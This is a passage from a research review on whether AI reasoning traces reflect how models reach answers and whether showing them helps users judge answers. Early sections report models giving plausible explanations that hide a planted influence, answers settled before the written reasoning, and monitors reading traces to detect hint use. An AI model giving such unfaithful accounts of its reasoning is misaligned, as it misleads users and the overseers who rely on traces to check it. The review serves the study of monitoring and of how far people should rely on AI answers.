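The sentence clearly affected the lists, which is strong evidence that text in a trace can determine an answer. Yet the explanations seldom included the real reason. The models typically wrote that they had aimed for a range of fields, or had favoured scientists whose work fell mainly within the century. These reasons are plausible, and a user would have no grounds to doubt them.

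The conditions were artificial, since the models hadn't come up with the reason themselves. The judging was also strict, because an explanation counted as disclosure only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, one for every altered trace, although some of the lists still included the item. If the rates cover those lists, they somewhat understate disclosure, especially for DeepSeek-R1. None of this could fully account for a gap as wide as the one for the extreme reason. In the smallest model, internal activity during the false explanations partly resembled a pattern that researchers associate with flattery, but a correlation in one small model is weak evidence of why the explanations were false.

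Asking a model why it gave an answer is therefore a poor way to find out. The reply may still help if it contains something the user can check, such as a source or a calculation.

### Changing a step and letting the model continue

Lists of famous people involve little reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) damaged one reasoning step and observed what followed, to test whether answers to actual problems depend on the steps.

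For example, a model might get a problem in which a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. The model writes that 23 − 20 = 3. The researcher changes the 3 to a 7, deletes everything after it and makes the model continue. If the model writes 7 + 6 = 13, it has followed the damaged step to a wrong answer. If it points out that 23 − 20 is 3 and finishes with 9, it has corrected the step. If it finishes with 9 without mentioning the 7, it reached the answer some way other than through the written subtraction.

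Jia and Mu tested three small open models, using only problems that the model had originally solved. With Gemma-2-9B, an altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (mathematical word problems), 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The model's ordinary accuracy on these benchmarks was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so the harder the task was for the model, the more its answer depended on what it had written.

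These three figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers altered numbers and operations on GSM8K but inserted misleading sentences on the other sets, such as a confident assertion that a wrong option was right. They therefore ran the missing combinations. Misleading sentences caused wrong answers in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K and 18.6% on a hard set of multi-step arithmetic problems. Altered numbers in that hard set caused wrong answers in 64.5% of cases. Both the difficulty of the problems and the kind of damage affect how often the answer is wrong.

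The best evidence comes from within MMLU, where the format and the alterations stayed the same. The share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a subject called global facts. The 40.9% for BIG-Bench Hard is probably too high. Two people who read a random sample from that set found that the model had followed the damaged step in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. Their 24% is still higher than the 15% they found for MMLU and the 0% for GSM8K.

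Llama-3.1-8B is less accurate than Gemma and followed the damaged reasoning more often on every set (12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%). A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did so in only 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8% of cases. Jia and Mu think it had learned to check its own work. Today's best models are far larger than any of these and find tasks easy that were hard for Gemma. If the pattern holds, their answers depend on the written steps only for much harder problems, but nobody has run this experiment on them.

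On an easy problem, then, a mistake in the trace is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, and a flawless trace is weak evidence about how the model reached it. On a hard problem, a wrong step is a serious warning. Jia and Mu worry that a monitor might notice such a step too late to stop the model. A person who reads the finished trace before acting on the answer avoids that problem but still has to spot the wrong step, which is least likely on hard problems.

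### Writing on after the answer is settled

If a model can answer an easy question without written steps, it may have the answer before it starts writing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the point at which the answer becomes fixed in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to predict the final answer while the model was still reasoning. They also cut the written reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. Then they gave the same partial reasoning to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reported whether the text had reached a final answer yet. When the probe can predict the answer long before a reader of the text can, the written reasoning does not show how settled the answer already is.

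One multiple-choice question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe's probability for the eventual answer was above 90% before the trace began and stayed above 90% throughout. On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, both the trace and the probe at first pointed to the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the trace and the probe switched to another answer at about the same time.

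Cases like the first were common on MMLU, where many questions mostly require recall, and much rarer on the harder GPQA. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe and the reading model improved as the trace went on, with zero meaning that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its trace lagged noticeably even on hard questions.

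Passages in which a model reconsiders or turns back are a little more trustworthy than the rest of its reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1's traces on MMLU, they made up 2% of steps when the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout, and 4.5% in the remaining traces. The difference is real but much weaker than Boppana and colleagues suggest when they write that such passages occur "almost exclusively" alongside large shifts in the probe's prediction, because the passages still appeared almost half as often in the traces where the probe was confident throughout.

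Going over an answer again is not dishonest, and it sometimes catches a mistake. But a long, even-handed discussion of four options suggests to the reader that all four had a chance, when very often they didn't. On MMLU, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence cut the text by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy.

### Running the model again from each step

A trace on a hard problem may contain hundreds of steps, and the experiments so far don't show which of them made the difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure this by resampling. They cut the trace just before a step and have the model complete it 50 times, then do the same from just after the step. The importance of the step is

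*P(same final answer | text up to and including the step) − P(same final answer | text before the step)*

"Same" here refers to the answer the model gave in the original trace. The definition comes from reinforcement learning, where the quantity is called the advantage of an action.

In one trace for a competition geometry problem, the model made two remarks that look much the same on the page but had different effects. It first wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem and would check again, which left the chance of reaching its eventual answer unchanged. About 85 steps later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. One sign was indeed wrong, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%.

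Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they can be at least 95% sure that it moved the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps are rare, making up 1.8% of the steps of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, with its reasoning mode off, and a smaller share with it on. The researchers then gave other AI models whole traces and had them rate every step. The best judge scored about one-ninth of what a perfect judge could have scored given the measurement noise.

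Training the judges for this task helped, mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. In those traces, 55–60% of the steps that the stronger trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% for importance were consequential, compared with 8–16% in traces that ended in a right answer. Part of this difference may come from wrong answers that the model produced only at the last moment, since a judge can learn to flag the final line.

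The judges were AI models, so the experiment doesn't directly show that people would fail too, although it gives little reason for optimism. A more important limit is that the score measures how much a step changes the chance of the final answer, not whether the argument needs it. Du and colleagues point out that a logically necessary step can therefore score zero. If a model always works out part of a formula correctly, writing that part down doesn't change the chance of the final answer, even though the argument fails without it. Readers can often recognise the logically necessary steps, which they need to verify the answer, but the text is a bad guide to the high-scoring steps, which show where the model's answer was decided.

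With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-1.7B had a better than even chance of the right answer throughout 61% of its traces, compared with 24% when the mode was off. Du and colleagues describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But every completion includes the rest of the reasoning, so the figure shows that the model reliably reaches the answer when it is allowed to write, not that it can answer at once, as it must in the experiments with shortened traces.

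Du and colleagues applied the same method to hints. They took 100 stories in which people had broadly agreed that the narrator was in the wrong, and added a hint to the prompt suggesting the opposite. Qwen3-1.7B gave the suggested answer 95% of the time with the hint and 37% of the time without it. At least one step was consequential in 58% of the traces without the hint, but in only 15% of those with it. With the hint, the answer was usually close to certain from the start, even if the trace went on to discuss the story at length.

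### When the model needs the trace

Most of the hints in these tests are very simple. A model can use the information that the answer is B without writing anything down, so the trace may easily omit it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, studied clues that take some work to use. It gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer, and checked whether an automated monitor could tell from the trace that the model had used a clue. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), when the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for the monitor to detect this.

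This fits the argument that long chains of dependent steps have to pass through the text, and Jia and Mu's finding that answers depend more on the written steps when a task is hard. METR recommends treating a trace as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning, rather than as the model's account of itself. A scratchpad can leave out the reasons for a decision and still contain the calculation behind it. OpenAI has also found that longer traces generally reveal more to a monitor, although Chen and colleagues found long traces that left out the hints.

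In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure two properties of a model's written reasoning, legibility and coverage. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that someone with the user's expertise would need to reach the same answer. An AI grader scores both from 0 to 4. The paper does not measure faithfulness, because nobody can observe a model's true reasoning well enough to compare the text with it.

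Five reasoning models scored 97% to 99.9% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99.4% for coverage on hard questions they had answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest coverage, and Qwen3-235B scored lowest on both measures. When the researchers scrambled traces or deleted important steps, the scores fell, as they should. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the grader, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar results as a second grader.

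For someone who wants to verify an answer, coverage arguably matters more than faithfulness, but the scores are less reassuring than they look. An AI model that can nearly solve the problem itself may rate a text as complete and easy to follow when an ordinary user would be lost, and some of these questions came from exams meant to challenge experts. Emmons and colleagues also left out every wrong answer, because they wanted to know whether successful reasoning is visible. Users will get wrong answers too, and they need to know what the traces look like in those cases and whether the mistake shows.

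METR's result also concerns detection by a monitor, and noticing that a model used a clue is a narrower task than judging whether an argument is sound. Many everyday influences, such as the user's opinion or a false statement in an attached document, can affect an answer without the model having to work anything out. For those, the hint tests are the better guide, and they suggest that a trace may or may not mention the influence.

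### A faithful trace can still be wrong

An answer can be wrong even if the written reasoning is perfectly faithful. In Young's experiment, every hint pointed to a wrong option. Claude judged that 7,161 traces openly relied on the hint, and all of them ended in an answer that the benchmark counts as wrong. A trace may accurately explain that the model doubts the professor but will defer to him, and still give B when the correct answer is C.

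Ordinary mistakes work the same way. If a model relies on the step 23 − 20 = 7 and goes on to answer 13, the trace is faithful because the mistake carried through to the answer. This helps readers only if they notice that 23 − 20 is not 7. The mistake is easy to spot in a problem about apples, but in a long trace about tax law or an unfamiliar illness, a false step may read as smoothly as the true ones around it. Experiments on models cannot show whether readers would catch it.

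## Experiments on users: does seeing the reasoning help people judge the answer?

Experiments on whether readers catch a false step usually start with questions that a model has answered, some correctly and some incorrectly. One group sees only the answers, another also sees some form of reasoning, and the researchers compare how well each group decides which answers to accept. Seven recent experiments used this design or a variant of it. Only two showed people the full trace of a reasoning model. The others used shorter texts, which the researchers had often edited to contain a known mistake or a particular tone.

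### Sorting right answers from wrong ones

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow a technical argument but were unlikely to solve the problems themselves. They recruited high-school graduates through Prolific and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each of its answers was right, and earned a base payment of $3 plus $0.25 for every correct judgement.

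Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answer, one also saw R1's full trace, and one saw a summary of the trace. The other two saw explanations written afterwards by a different model, DeepSeek-V3, which had the answer but not R1's reasoning. A one-sided explanation argued that the answer was right, while a two-sided explanation gave reasons for and against it. The gap in the table is the difference between the two acceptance rates.

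| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Gap (points) | Rated the text helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 | – |
| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 | 56.5 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 64.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 | 83.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 | 72.4 |

Palod and colleagues' figures suggest that the full reasoning trace helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, although their abstract calls traces "persuasive but not informative" and describes the two-sided explanation as the only version that really helped. People with the full trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. A text that only persuaded would have raised both rates. The gap between the two rates was as wide with the full trace as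 with the two-sided explanation.

The accuracy scores in the paper offer a check on this. Half the answers were wrong, so a group's accuracy is the average of two shares: the right answers it accepted and the wrong answers it rejected. It follows that

*wrong answers accepted = right answers accepted + 1 − 2 × accuracy*

For people with the full trace, this gives 0.760 + 1 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or 55%. The same calculation gives 53% for the bare answer and 47% for the two-sided explanation. These results differ from the table by at most about a point because the paper's two sets of figures don't quite match.

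The experiment was too small to settle the question either way. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements by 25 people, and the 54% rate for the full trace has a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 63%. The significance tests compare every other group with the two-sided group, so none of them compares the trace with the bare answer. By a rough calculation, the 15-point rise in acceptance of right answers is 2.2 standard errors. That is suggestive, but the calculation overstates the evidence because it treats judgements by the same person as independent.

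Two of the 12 tests on accuracy and acceptance had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. The two-sided group judged more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), and the one-sided group accepted more wrong answers than the two-sided group (p = 0.017). Neither result would be significant after a strict correction for 12 tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.004. There is very little evidence that two-sided explanations work better than full traces. Those two groups were equally accurate, and the seven-point difference in accepted wrong answers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.139).

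Two-sided explanations are still promising because they give the reader a reason to doubt the answer, which a model's case for its own answer usually lacks. But the reasons against an answer can have little substance. In one example, R1 solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1, without finding any in the solution. A model can write objections like these about any answer. Still, people who saw two-sided explanations accepted somewhat more right answers than people who saw no explanation, so the explanations did not simply make people suspicious of everything.

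Participants were poor judges of what helped them. They rated one-sided explanations helpful most often, and accepted the most wrong answers with them. When they called a full trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time, compared with 36% and 67% when they called the trace unhelpful. Most of the answers behind the "unhelpful" traces and summaries were wrong. One possible reason is that R1 writes messier traces when it has difficulty, and readers notice the mess, which a tidy summary would hide, even if they can't find the mistake.

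### Working through problems with a chatbot

Fernandes and colleagues came closer to ordinary chatbot use, where people usually want to solve a problem rather than grade the chatbot. They had 559 people answer ten logical reasoning questions in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, using an AI assistant. Participants had to consult the assistant at least once per question and could ask it anything else they liked. The researchers chose questions on which the models got five out of ten, so anyone who copied every answer would have scored about five.

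| Shown by the assistant | Average score out of 10 | Own estimate of score | Trust in the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Full trace | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |
| Summary with the answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |

Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both kinds of reasoning would raise scores. Neither did, and the full-trace group did clearly worse than the others. But that group also used a different model, the much smaller open model gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full traces. The two models had the same average score on the ten questions, but they may have made different kinds of mistakes, and the smaller one may have answered follow-up questions less well. People in this group also had to press a button to see the model's answer. The researchers hoped this delay would encourage independent thought, which makes the low score more surprising.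 With these differences between the groups, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from the trace.

The comparison between the summary and the bare answer is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust but left scores practically unchanged, a disappointing result for the format most companies have chosen. However, people who saw summaries could have accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect answers, and these effects would roughly cancel out on a test where the AI is right half the time. The paper does not report the two acceptance rates separately.

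People in all three groups greatly overestimated their scores. Their estimates were also almost unrelated to their actual scores, with correlations of about 0.1 or less. People also rated their confidence after every question. On average, they were only 5 to 7 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and seeing the reasoning did not widen this difference. People who said they carefully planned and monitored their work with AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

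Participants' comments suggest why the trace helped them so little. About 35% of the full-trace group said they had mostly taken their answers from the AI, and one of them "just followed exactly what it suggested". Another 21% said they had formed their own answer first, then compared it with the model's reasoning. About 10% found the trace a burden, and some asked the assistant to shorten or simplify it. In the summary group, 28% said they mostly took the AI's answers and 29% said they compared them with their own. These self-reports may be no more accurate than the participants' estimates of their scores.

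### When the user knows something the model does not

In both experiments, the model had all the information the participants had. But a manager, a doctor or a customer often knows something the model was never told. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested how seeing a model's reasoning affects people's use of such knowledge.

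Their 752 participants, also from Prolific, played hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, they saw ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which stood for what an interviewer learns by meeting someone. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had this third rating, and the researchers told participants so. Everyone studied the same ten past hiring decisions. For each candidate, they made an initial choice, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final choice. Each correct choice, initial or final, earned 7.5 cents.

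A formula determined who was worth hiring, and it gave personality fit the most weight. Suppose a candidate is rated 4 for education, 4 for experience and 1 for fit. The AI receives only the two high ratings and may recommend hiring, but a participant who also sees the fit rating has good reason to refuse. The researchers set the weights so that people with all three ratings would judge better than the AI, and people with only two would judge worse.

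One group saw the words "AI is thinking" and then the recommendation. A second group also read a brief line of reasoning, and a third read a longer text with three lines of reasoning that all led to the same recommendation. The text appeared word by word, as it does in commercial chatbots.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, two ratings (%) | Agreed with the AI, three ratings (%) | Accuracy gained from the third rating (points) |
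|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 77.3 | 18.2 |
| Brief | 90.0 | 81.3 | 16.2 |
| Long | 90.7 | 81.7 | 15.0 |

When people had only two ratings, agreeing with the AI slightly more was sensible because it was the better judge. When they had a third rating that the AI lacked, every group rightly agreed with it less often, but agreement fell less among those who had read its reasoning. They had already committed to a choice and knew which rating the AI lacked, so laziness and ignorance of the missing rating are poor explanations. The length of the reasoning had no detectable effect on agreement.

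Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning made people use their own knowledge less. The smaller gains in accuracy are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because each gain is accuracy with three ratings minus accuracy with two, and showing the reasoning modestly raised accuracy with two. If, for example, it raised that accuracy from 60% to 62% while accuracy with three ratings stayed at 78%, the gain would fall from 18 points to 16, although people made no worse use of their knowledge. The rise in agreement with three ratings, from 77.3% to more than 81%, doesn't have this problem, but it includes agreement with both good and bad recommendations, so it doesn't by itself measure overreliance.

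The effects were also small. A four-point difference in agreement is less than one candidate in 20, and the largest reduction in accuracy gain, 3.2 points, is about two-thirds of a candidate in 20. An employer that screens thousands of applicants might care about that, but a single manager would not notice it.

### Flaws that readers notice and flaws they miss

Whether seeing the reasoning helps probably depends on whether its mistakes are visible. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo. Participants became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself, and looked for sources to confirm details.

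The team then ran an experiment with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies using ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity. Some replies were right and some wrong, some included an explanation, and some included links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People were also more confident after reading an explanation and said they were less likely to ask a follow-up question, which removes one chance to catch a mistake.

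People relied on wrong answers less when the explanation contained a contradiction than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. The researchers used contradictions that arose naturally in the models' replies rather than assigning them to questions at random, so the questions that produced contradictions may have differed in other ways.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, controlled the flaws more tightly. They recruited 800 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw one case consisting of a picture, a description of a situation, an AI's step-by-step explanation and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail. They asked each worker whether the reasoning contained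 a factual or logical error.

| Explanation | Said it contained an error (%) | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About two-thirds of people noticed a contradiction or an invented detail, but most didn't notice a missing step. To notice one, a reader has to know or work out what should have been there, while a contradiction is visible on the page. Some of the removed steps may also have seemed too obvious to state, in which case leaving them out isn't much of a flaw. Detection rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because nobody asks chatbot users to look for errors. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common flaw in explanations that six AI models wrote themselves.

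People who missed an error went on to trust the system about as much as people who had read a sound explanation. People who agreed with the verdict found fewer errors, but the experiment can't show which caused which. They may read less critically when they like the conclusion, or they may reject a conclusion because they found an error. Moral questions seldom have a right answer that everyone accepts, so the study measures how closely people read, not whether they reached the correct view.

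Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, showed 68 people six replies each to factual questions with definite answers. Three replies had sound reasoning and three had a planted flaw. People accepted the answer 94% of the time when the reasoning was sound and 86% of the time when it was flawed. This modest difference may not be progress towards appropriate reliance, because in the paper's example the answer is right in both versions. The question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The flawed reasoning first places Miami in California, then notes that it lies on the Atlantic and correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. Rejecting that answer because of the bad argument would be a mistake.

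The experiment therefore shows that people notice flawed reasoning and judge the answer less favorably because of it, but not that they become better at spotting wrong answers. Sun and colleagues also write that flawed reasoning lowered trust more than showing none, but the experiment cannot support this because every group saw some reasoning.

### Confident wording

Both teams also varied how confident the model sounded. Sun and colleagues ended some replies with a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning", ended others with an expression of doubt, and added nothing to the rest. People accepted 96% of the answers with the confident sentence, 91% with no added sentence and 84% with the doubtful one. The added sentence was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound, but acceptance differed by 12 points between the confident and doubtful versions, compared with 8 points for an actual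 flaw in the reasoning.

Park and colleagues varied the wording throughout the explanation, using words like "might" and "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" in the confident one. About 50% of people reported an error in hedged explanations, 47% in neutral ones and 41% in confident ones. The drop was largest when the flaw was a missing step, which was already the hardest flaw to notice.

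These percentages seem to include the sound explanations, because they average about 46%, while the average for the three kinds of flaw alone is about 58%. A confident tone may therefore have made people less likely to report an error, whether or not there was one. That would still be a problem for anyone who depends on human readers to find mistakes, but it is different from failing to notice real ones.

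Sun and colleagues found that expressed certainty raised trust, whereas Park and colleagues found almost the same trust for all three tones. The designs may explain the difference. Sun's participants each saw confident, doubtful and unmarked replies one after another and could compare them, while Park's each saw only one explanation. Someone who uses one chatbot every day is perhaps closer to Park's participants, and could read less critically without feeling any more trust.

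### Sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment with the fictional Theta, links to sources made people rely less on wrong answers, which explanations did not. Links also made people rely more on right answers, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. Of all the additions tested, sources are therefore the easiest for a designer to defend.

This fits Fok and Weld's view of useful explanations, because a reader who doubts a claim about the Olympics can open the link and check it. An explanation without sources comes from the same model as the answer and may repeat the mistake in different words.

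Sources have weaknesses too. Language models sometimes cite pages that don't support the claim or don't exist, and Kim and colleagues came across such problems in their own studies. They also cite an earlier experiment in which participants rarely clicked on the links. Even an unopened link could make an answer look well supported, as a confident tone can. And readers can use a source to check where the Olympics took place, but there may be no page to consult for a new mathematical argument or a plan for a particular business.

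### The layouts people prefer

Developers can also change how the reasoning is laid out. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited through announcements in university classes. GPT-5 answered problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge in all six formats, and the researchers kept only the problems it got right every time. They then planted a single error in some of the texts. The table shows how often people reported an error in a correct text (a false alarm) and how often they identified the faulty step in a flawed one.

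| Format | Preferred overall (%) | False alarms (%) | Found the faulty step (%) | Ease of understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6 | 12.5 | 60.0 | 3.66 |
| Plain steps | 22 | 7.7 | 95.5 | 4.12 |
| Steps behind the most common of several answers | 0 | 12.5 | 73.2 | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26 | 19.2 | 57.1 | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller problems | 22 | 20.8 | 90.5 | 3.28 |
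| General template, then solution | 14 | 17.4 | 52.2 | 3.08 |

The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding errors, while plain steps were the best. Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured layouts that don't help them check. A plan may look organised and complete but give the reader two places to look for an error instead of one.

The evidence for this is thin. The plan was more popular than plain steps by only 13 people to 11. Each participant searched for errors in only one problem, so every percentage is based on a few dozen judgements at most. For example, the false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would correspond to 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, in random order, so they could compare later versions with earlier ones. Ordinary readers see only one version and would probably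 find fewer errors.

It is clearer that the structured formats did not make the argument easier to follow. When Lim and colleagues asked which step led most directly to the answer, participants often disagreed, and they disagreed more when the reasoning was laid out as a plan, smaller problems or a template than as plain steps. Headings show where each part begins and ends, but readers still have to work out which claims the answer depends on.

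### Where the experiments agree and conflict

Four of the seven experiments compared some form of reasoning with a bare answer, and in all four at least one form made people more inclined to trust the AI or go along with it. Brief reasoning influenced the hiring managers about as much as long reasoning did, and summaries raised trust as much as full traces among the people answering law-school questions. Showing summaries instead of traces may save users time, but these results give no reason to expect that it will make them more cautious.

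The experiments disagree about whether seeing reasoning makes people rely on more wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that explanations had this effect, but Palod and colleagues found that full traces did not. The kind of text may partly explain the difference. An explanation in a chatbot's finished reply argues for one answer throughout, while R1's traces include second thoughts and repeated checks, which may reveal that the model is struggling. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted the most wrong answers when they saw one-sided explanations written by DeepSeek-V3, which resemble a chatbot's finished reply. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by showing readers the same trace with and without its hesitations.

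Full traces helped slightly in one experiment, in a group of 25 people. They seemed to do harm in another, where the trace came from a different model. Neither result is strong enough to outweigh the other. A larger experiment that used one model throughout, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, could probably settle the question and would not be difficult to run.

### Why experts may differ

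Paid online participants are a reasonable stand-in for members of the public who ask a chatbot about something unfamiliar, but a much worse one for a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis. A doctor may notice that an argument has skipped an examination, the kind of flaw that most of the Mechanical Turk workers missed. Chen and colleagues point out that expertise could work in either direction, since experts may have more confidence in their own knowledge or may give extra credit to reasoning that uses the vocabulary of their profession.

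The little evidence these experiments offer about expertise is hard to interpret. Palod and colleagues asked people before each problem whether they knew how to solve it. Those who said they knew the answer immediately judged 80% of the AI's answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 64% when they also saw the reasoning trace. Those who said they could not solve the problem judged 47% correctly without the trace and 59% with it. Perhaps a trace distracts people who know the answer and helps people who don't. But people rated their own knowledge, the most confident group was small, and knowing how to solve one exam problem is very different from professional expertise. In the law-school experiment, the 39 participants who had taken the real LSAT scored slightly lower than the rest.

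Professionals also work under different conditions. A wrong judgement cost these participants 25 cents or less, and the maze experiments showed that people accept fewer wrong suggestions when more money is at stake. A doctor has far more to lose, but may have only a few minutes per patient. She can also order a test or ask a colleague, whereas the participants mostly had to decide from the text on the screen. None of the experiments followed people over weeks or months. A radiologist who reads a model's reports every day eventually learns how some of the cases turned out. That could teach her which arguments to distrust, or she might see so few failures that she stops reading the arguments.

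## Experiments on judgement and learning when AI advice is at hand

People can rely on an AI just because it offers an answer, without studying its reasoning. To measure this, researchers compare people who can ask an AI with people who can't. Some studies test how well each group answers the question it is given. Others take the AI away afterwards and test what people have learned.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

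In a puzzle from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Psychologists use the test to see whether people stop to question their first idea.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles of this kind, reworded so that fewer would recognise them. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT in a window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation. Participants didn't have to consult it or follow its advice.

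Participants with the chatbot opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles for which they never consulted it. They were also more confident in their answers than people who worked alone, at 77 compared with 65 on a 100-point scale, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. People who happened to get more wrong answers from it were not clearly less confident.

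Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They contrast it with using a tool, such as a calculator, to support one's own thinking. Across their three experiments, they classed 73.2% of the cases in which someone consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer as surrender. But they counted every acceptance of a wrong answer as surrender without observing how much thought went into it, so some people may have considered the explanation carefully and found it convincing.

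The 79.8% also overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given its wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People asked the chatbot about only 52.8% of those puzzles, so if it made no difference to the rest, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points on the puzzles they asked about, which is still a large effect. Shaw noted in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that the rates of following advice apply only to people who chose to open the chat, and they may have been the least sure of themselves.

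### Questions that people could decline to answer

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still admit that they don't know an answer when an AI is available. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

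The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model would probably make up an answer. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got the questions wrong. In most of the experiments, participants who asked for advice saw one of its recorded wrong answers. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

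| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI (%) | Declined, with AI (%) | Correct, no AI (%) | Correct, with AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44 | 3 | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| 3 | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| 3 | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 4 | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| 4 | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

With AI advice available, people almost stopped declining to answer. In the last three experiments, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% among those who weren't paid for accuracy. The second experiment also measured self-reported confidence, which rose on average from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

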